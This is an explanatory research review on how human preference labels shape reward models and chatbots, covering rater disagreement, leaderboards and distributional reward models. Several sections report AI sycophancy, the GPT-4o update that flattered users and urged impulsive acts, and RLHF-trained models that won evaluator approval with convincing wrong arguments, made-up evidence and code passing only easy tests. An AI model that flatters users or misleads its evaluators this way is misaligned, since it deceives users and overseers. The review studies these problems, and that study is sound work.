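For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer out of five for helpfulness. The researchers treated the answer a rater scored higher as the one that rater preferred.

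One study of the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes, but the disagreement rates alone can't establish this. If four raters had the same preferences, never declared a tie, and each gave the wrong label 12% of the time, they would still disagree on about 40% of pairs.

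Their main evidence comes from reading contested pairs and classifying the likely causes:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Different readings of an ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
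| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. In another, a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer was written as a server's description of itself, and the other was a command prompt ready for input.

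The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement without asking the raters, and the three researchers who classified the same pairs agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even when two answers differ in length, raters may disagree about them for another reason. Stronger evidence would be that raters who preferred the short answer about necklaces also tended to prefer short answers in other pairs. MultiPref's 189 raters labelled about 225 pairs each on average, which should be enough to check this.

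### Disagreement between groups

If disagreement follows people's backgrounds, the choice of raters affects which model looks best. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, including samples designed to match the UK and US populations. Most participants had six conversations with chatbots, two each about anything they liked, something related to their values, and something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Ghafouri and colleagues later looked for inconsistencies in these ratings.

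Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. With random samples of 100 people, the top ten models had fairly similar chances of coming first. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, given how much the rankings varied between random samples. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a model could rank lower in a region because people there asked about different things. The researchers reduced this problem by balancing the three types of conversation, but topics still varied within each type.

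They also simulated letting a sample of people choose one model for everyone. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model with a lower average rating. When 100 white US participants chose instead of a representative sample of 100, the US sample as a whole did better on average, but non-white participants did worse.

No model was the first choice of most US participants. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. Most participants might still prefer it to any single rival. Under the Luce model, if the other three are equally popular, participants would choose it over each of them 71% of the time in a direct comparison.

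In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of different people judging different conversations by having 123 US raters judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation, and the researchers counted the rater's judgement as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". After removing 19 raters for careless work, they had 104 judgements of every conversation. About 60% of the judgements were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

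Agreement varied between racial and ethnic groups, but which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular response. Reliability measures usually correct for the agreement expected by chance, but the share choosing the most popular response doesn't. A group that called almost everything safe could therefore have a high share but low reliability.

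The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. Random mistakes would rarely change the majority verdict of about 100 people, so the expert and the raters probably applied different standards. The experts wrote guidelines for raters as part of their job, and may have been following a policy while the raters relied on their own sense of what was dangerous.

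National differences may be smaller than disagreements within a country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The survey covered two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. For each everyday request, participants chose among an answer from each end of a dimension, a balanced answer and a language model's default answer.

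People within each country varied widely on both dimensions, but the dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. If that is right, giving each country its own chatbot would leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

Some of the variation within countries is probably chance. Each participant saw 20 requests, about 14 of them on these two dimensions, or perhaps seven on each. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, someone who chose at random among the three hand-picked answers to each of seven requests would typically score about 0.15 away from the middle. A stronger test of whether the variation reflects values would check whether people's choices on half the requests predict their choices on the rest.

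### Answers too alike to reveal a disagreement

Raters can also appear to agree because they never saw the answers that would divide them. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would like an answer that draws on faith, and others would like a secular one. If both of the answers they compare are secular, they may all choose the clearer one. The labels would then show perfect agreement, even though the raters disagree about whether the answer should draw on faith.

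Sets of candidate answers often seem to leave out some values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated four answers to each everyday request in the usual way, by sampling them independently from one model. Averaged over 21 models, only 15% of these sets included an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% included one that leaned towards security. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar ones less likely.

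To test how the choice of answers affects training, the researchers had an AI judge label answers to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, such as traditional over secular. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled answers beat the original model on that value only about half the time, even though PRISM's original answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. The judge had clear and consistent preferences in every case, so the failures came from the choice of answers, not from unreliable raters. Because the judge was simulating preferences, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people's less consistent labels.

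Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers. High agreement on these prompts is better evidence of shared preferences than high agreement on near-identical answers. However, a developer who deliberately chooses divisive answers will find more disagreement than occurs in ordinary use.

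### When a close vote and a landslide become the same label

Even when raters see answers that divide them, developers can lose the record of that disagreement by combining the labels. If raters prefer the first answer by 55 to 45 in one pair and by 95 to 5 in another, a majority vote gives both pairs the same label.

The loss is smaller when the developer keeps every label. Bradley–Terry training then gives score gaps of 0.20 for the close pair and 2.94 for the landslide. One random rater's label for each of many similar pairs gives the same gaps on average, provided that the reward model treats those pairs alike. Majority votes change those gaps:

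| Labels used for each of many similar pairs | Gap when raters split 55–45 | Gap when raters split 95–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater's label, or one random rater's | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| Majority of three random raters | 0.30 | 4.92 |
| Majority of five random raters | 0.38 | 6.76 |
| Majority of all raters | No limit | No limit |

Larger panels exaggerate the gap more because they make the majority more likely to win each vote. With $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, set to 1, reinforcement learning on every rater's labels would multiply the odds of the landslide winner over its rival by 19. Training on the majority votes of three raters would multiply them by about 137. Majority voting is reasonable when the minority has made a mistake, but otherwise it makes the chatbot favour the popular answer more strongly than the raters did.

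Some developers discard contested pairs. NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement. This avoids labeling one response as better when raters disagreed, but it also removes the evidence that they were divided, so the reward model has to score similar answers without having been trained on such cases.

### How reward models score contested pairs

In principle, a reward model trained on every rater's label should give almost equal scores to two answers that split raters evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on new pairs. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, combined across raters. The average gap between its predicted scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority's choice and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. When raters had strong preferences in both directions,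 the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

On MultiPref, training a Bradley–Terry reward model on individual labels instead of majority labels made it less confident, but no better at detecting disagreement. The average win rate it predicted for the answer it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on ties. When the researchers used a small score gap as a sign that raters had split, the AUROC was 0.44 with individual labels and 0.46 with majority labels. AUROC is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing would give 0.50. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40.

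The labels therefore contained information that the models did not apply to new answers. This is difficult partly because a small gap can reflect either raters who are indifferent or raters who are split into two opposing groups.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge also failed to reflect disagreement between people. It named a winner on 76% of MultiPref pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and on 73% of pairs where they agreed. Some of the contested pairs came from prompts designed to elicit harmful replies and had one answer that complied and one that refused. In those pairs, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing human raters with a judge like this would make labels more uniform by favoring one side of the disagreement.

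### Asking people for their criteria

A developer could ask raters what they want from an answer as well as which answer they prefer. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 sensitive requests and explained their choices. They also rated written criteria for a good answer and could add their own. OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed more often on political content, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

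OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec that had broad support, and left disagreements among participants for later work. The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the document because, as OpenAI notes, the AI model had previously trained on data related to human preferences, which may have influenced how it interpreted the rules.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, with importance ratings from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"). On whether universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion was that the answer should give arguments on both sides, and another was that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. Both had positive average ratings, though no answer could fully satisfy both. A preference label would not reveal that conflict. However, unless the researchers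 had supplied a criterion in advance, only the person who wrote it rated it, so a positive average can represent one person's opinion.

The researchers also combined the criteria into one score per answer and tested it on new answers. The score predicted which of two answers an individual would choose slightly more than 60% of the time, and which had the higher average ranking in the group about 75% of the time. Some difference is unavoidable, because if people split 65 to 35 on a pair, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice will be wrong for 35% of them.

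They also produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, which they acknowledge often reflects the dominant views among participants. The criteria make it easier to see what a compromise leaves out, but someone still has to decide which ones to keep.

### Telling error from unclear instructions, different readings and different values

Raters could disagree about the necklace answers for at least four reasons. A rater might choose the long answer by mistake. The instructions might not specify whether to reward detail. One rater might take "helpful" to mean thorough, and another might take it to mean quick to use. Or two raters might agree on what each answer offers but disagree about whether the extra detail is worth the reader's time.

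Repeated judgements can help to estimate how much disagreement comes from error. Suppose each rater has settled preferences, and everyone makes independent errors at the same rate. If raters agree with themselves a share $w$ of the time and with one another a share $b$ of the time, the chance that two raters' settled preferences differ is

$$d=\frac{w-b}{2w-1}$$

If raters agree with themselves 85% of the time when they repeat a comparison, and with one another 73% of the time, then $d$, the share of comparisons on which two raters' underlying judgments differ, is about 17%. If both figures are 73%, random error alone can explain the disagreement. But repeating comparisons doesn't reveal whether a rater consistently misreads the instructions.

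To measure the effect of unclear instructions, a developer could give more detailed ones to a random subset of raters. If those raters are told to assume a reader in a hurry and most then choose the short answer, the original instructions were probably causing much of the disagreement. Raters may also disagree because the user's request is ambiguous. Clearer instructions won't help them determine what the user meant, so the developer would need to test versions of the request that state it explicitly.

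It is hard to tell whether raters disagree because they define "helpful" differently or because they have different values. Raters could first judge each answer's accuracy, completeness and ease of reading, then choose the more helpful one. If they agree about those qualities but not about the overall choice, they may be defining the word differently or giving the qualities different weights. The developer could then supply a definition, such as "saves the reader time". If agreement rises, different definitions caused some of the disagreement. But raters might be following the definition without accepting it, so the developer should also ask which answer they would want for themselves.

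The evidence that raters hold different values is strongest when their disagreement survives these checks and each rater's other choices predict which side they take. Testing this requires several raters per pair and many pairs per rater. DICES meets both conditions, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from noise. Community Alignment has at least ten raters on some prompts and a median of 67 comparisons per rater, and raters explained 44% of their choices. Those explanations could reveal a misreading or an unusual definition, though people can invent a reason after choosing.

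## Raters' choices compared with accuracy and users' interests

Raters can be consistent and agree with one another but still be wrong. Checking whether they are requires an outside standard, such as a known correct answer or a careful fact-check.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score the quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides on a scale of 1 to 5. Language models wrote most of these texts. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misreporting information from the request lowered it much less.

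The error marks were also unreliable. As an attention check, the researchers showed some texts beside the wrong request. This mismatch makes a text less relevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in the mismatched texts. The researchers suspect that raters formed a low opinion of the whole text, which influenced every other judgement.

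In a second experiment, the researchers gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Tone might change the number of real errors, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Compared with those checks, crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more in assertive texts. They also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer, so a real difference in accuracy can't explain the increase. However, the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

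In one experiment, texts that sounded more assertive got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of the higher scores may be deserved, since a writer who knows the answer has reason to sound sure. Raters scored each text on its own, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that tell users they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict the rater's choice. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently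 one of the best predictors that an answer would be chosen. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

Training can turn a bias of that size into a large one. Suppose an answer that agrees with the user beats an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time. The gap between their scores is then 0.24. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by only 1.3 if $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for drift, is 1, but by 11 if $\beta$ is 0.1. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the direction of the change depends on whether raters tend to prefer an answer that endorses the user's view or one that is true.

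Sharma and colleagues then tested such comparisons directly, using 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for comments. To produce a sycophantic answer, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

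Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters were not the users in the conversations, so they had no stated views of their own to defend. Their choices on the hard cases probably reflect difficulty telling a persuasive falsehood from the truth.

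Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the labels were at most one of its causes.

Later work shows that the bias varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measures how often the winning answer is the more agreeable one. Voters in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and raters in HH-RLHF often reward validation, whereas raters in Community Alignment often penalise it. Users are often right, so rewarding agreement isn't always a mistake. But a reward model trained on many conversations in which the user is right may learn to give agreement a high score even when the user is wrong.

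*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, since its voters judge answers to their own questions. Community Alignment fits it less well, because its raters also started their own conversations. The comparison is inconclusive because the datasets also differ in their instructions and in how developers generated the answers.

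### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training raises human approval faster than accuracy. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each argument. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

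The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning against three different rewards. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but people approved more of the outputs and made more mistakes in judging them:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
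| Passages, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't making less effort. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the starting model's program.

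Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the software cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could not check answers against it. When the model being trained could not find the right answer either, it could improve its reward only by sounding more plausible.

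The critics reran the case that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as reward rose. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming models, although they found that the software had also shortened about a third of the programming prompts.

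In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues said that developers with limited computing power often shorten inputs. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who can't check a long article in the time available. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to study hurried supervision, but it makes the experiment weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does.

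Evaluators approved more than 40% of the wrong arguments about passages even before reinforcement learning. In three minutes, a person reading 250 words a minute can read about a fifth of an average passage, so evaluators often had to judge the argument instead of the evidence. People comparing two long answers in a chat window may be in the same position.

### What preference datasets reward

These experiments tested biases that the researchers already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data suggest the features. For each of seven datasets, they trained a small network to describe how the two answers in a pair differ, using up to 32 features of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then put each feature into words, and the researchers estimated how it changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.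 Some of the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
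| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Voters on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote against refusals, including correct refusals of harmful requests, while raters in HH-RLHF prefer those refusals. Developers often mix such datasets, which may give the reward model contradictory training signals.

These estimates are correlations and can mislead. Three-quarters of the raters in Community Alignment describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so the large penalty for sustainability is unlikely to reflect hostility to the environment. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so the raters were probably right to mark those answers down. But a reward model could wrongly apply the same penalty when someone asks how to cut their household's emissions.

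Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results don't measure how labels compare with accuracy. On a safety test, a reward model trained on LMArena votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases, when guessing would have given 25%. The researchers then reversed a small part of the labels, those on the 1,000 pairs that most clearly set a refusal against an unsafe answer. This raised the figure to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other tests.

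### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval also misled OpenAI about a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

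The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

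Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the formal pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the positive user data more weight than the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

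The company then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an opt-in trial phase for users. In an earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

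The changes shipped together, so the case can't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI published no figures and no comparison that removed one change at a time. A thumbs-up also rates one answer without comparing it to another, so it isn't a preference label. Users choose when to click, so the people who leave feedback may differ from those who don't.

The case is better evidence about testing than about training. The trial collected thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. Some users may have wanted a warmer chatbot, which is a reasonable preference. But an angry user may like an answer that makes them angrier, and a developer can't count on such users to notice the effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic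 models more and rated them as less biased.

### Leaderboards built from users' votes

LMArena also uses its votes to rank models. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals their names. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

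A model can gain votes with long, heavily formatted answers. To separate style from content, the operators can add terms to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\gamma\cdot(s_A-s_B)\big)$$

where $r_A$ is now model A's score on the logistic scale, $s_A$ lists the length and formatting of its answer, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters respond to each. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang did this in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered more than formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews several studies, also reports that controlling for length substantially reorders models ranked by crowd votes.

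However, length explains only a small part of the votes. The same review cites a test in which an AI judge that followed the rule of preferring longer answers matched 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. A small bias can still reorder models whose scores are close. Adjusting for length doesn't necessarily produce the true ranking, because a longer answer sometimes wins by including something the reader needs.

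Votes against refusals also affect LMArena's ranking. Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores after reversing the votes that favoured unsafe answers over refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would turn an even contest into one it wins 66% of the time, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

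In April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental chat version of Maverick had reached second place on LMArena. The version Meta had released for download was different, and it later entered the ranking about 30 places lower. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions.

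In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Private testing can inflate a ranking even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score too high by chance. The highest of 27 such scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true score. An error of that size can't explain a gap of 30 places, so voters probably did prefer the experimental version's answers, though the votes don't show whether those answers were more useful.

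### Faults in the labels and faults of the single score

Using several scores instead of one would not correct for the errors that raters miss. The crowdworkers were asked about factual accuracy separately and still overlooked errors in assertive texts, so a reward model with a separate accuracy score would learn the same bias from their answers.

Even when raters judge each quality correctly, a single score can favour the wrong answer by giving one quality too much weight. Suppose a developer combines two rewards with weights that add up to 1. The main reward favours a candid answer by 1, and the reward from user feedback favours a flattering answer by 2. If user feedback has a weight of 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.4. If the weight rises to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, although neither reward has changed. The account of the GPT-4o update is consistent with this kind of shift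 in weights. Developers can reverse such a shift if they have kept the two rewards separate.

Reward models also make mistakes that raters don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one feature of an answer at a time: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The reward models it tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. On average, the features correlated positively with the models' preferences (0.36) and weakly negatively with people's (−0.12). The people in this study did not share the models' preference for jargon, so the labels don't explain all of that preference.

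Correcting the score afterwards can remove good judgements along with bad ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study in which two methods of reducing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on requests where raters had preferred the longer answer.

### Better instructions, expert raters and more time

These findings may reflect the judgments of hurried people without specialist knowledge. Hosking and colleagues expect trained, well-paid raters to make fewer such mistakes, although they did not test this. Their own closer checks found errors that the crowdworkers had missed. OpenAI's expert testers also noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update that did not show up in the user data.

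Three to five people without a time limit established the correct answers to the questions about the passages that Wen and colleagues used, so people can answer these questions well when they have time to read. Time is less useful without the evidence. One of the two reward models for passages learned from judges who had no time limit but could not read the whole passage, and training against it still made evaluators approve more wrong answers. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passage in training, accuracy rose even though the reward model had learned from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes. They also changed the language model and prompt, but restoring the shortened passages removed most of the gain.

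The programmers could run the code and write their own tests, but they still approved nearly half of the wrong programs after the model was trained. All ten were students with ten minutes for each program, so professional reviewers might do better. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability.

The evidence on instructions is mixed. Community Alignment's raters often penalised validation, so human labels don't have to reward flattery, but its instructions may not be the reason. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a Gemma language model to choose between answers according to Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Forcing that weight to be zero or negative made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.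 A person might follow the principles more closely than Gemma did, but a developer who relies on written guidance should check the resulting labels.

Experts can also differ from ordinary raters because they apply a different standard, as the safety expert in DICES probably did. Their labels are clearly better for checking whether a program works or a quotation is real, but subject expertise gives them much less authority on how blunt a grieving user would want a chatbot to be.

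## Training experiments with models that keep more than one score

Raters' mistakes affect any reward model trained on their labels, but other errors come from reducing those labels to one score per answer. Single scores can't represent a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a small gap between two scores doesn't show whether raters were indifferent or divided. If these errors matter in practice, reward models that keep more information should do better than scalar ones. Researchers have tried keeping a range of scores for each answer, a prediction for each pair, a score for each quality and a score for each user.

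### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda theorem, also proposed distributional preference learning, a way to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, each with its own probability. The range should be narrow if everyone values the answer similarly, and wide if its value depends on who judges it or what instructions they had.

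In one version, an answer's possible scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the mean of $a$ is 1 higher, it wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. Another version gives each answer a probability for every score on a fixed list. More data won't necessarily shrink the spread, because it represents differences between contexts, not a shortage of labels.

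The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some labels record the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together. They then compared the scores for pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to requests designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards:

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
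|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by low score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, ranked by low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Keeping a distribution did not help when answers were ranked by their mean scores. The distributional models then favoured harmful answers more often than the scalar model did. The improvement came from ranking each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, which it has an estimated 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve, that is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −0.33, so it ranks below an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of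 0.3, which gets 0.30.

Ranking by low scores avoids answers that some people would judge very badly. A scalar model doesn't give the developer this choice, because it has already merged the two kinds of judgement. Ranking this way makes sense for dangerous requests, but in the college example each answer is some students' least favourite, so the lowest scores don't show which one to give. The test measured only the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

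The distributions were more clearly useful for detecting that the labels were mixed. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the bell-curve model, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The share was lowest with mixed labels in both versions, but the versions differ too much on the same labels for either to be an absolute measure of disagreement.

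The method also ignores how a rater's scores for different answers are related. Suppose answer A is written in a style that half of raters love and half hate, but everyone prefers A+, which is A with a small error corrected. The model draws the two scores independently, as if different raters had judged the two answers. If it gave both answers the correct wide distributions, it would predict that A+ wins only 75% of the time. It could predict the unanimous preference only if its distributions did not show the disagreement about style.

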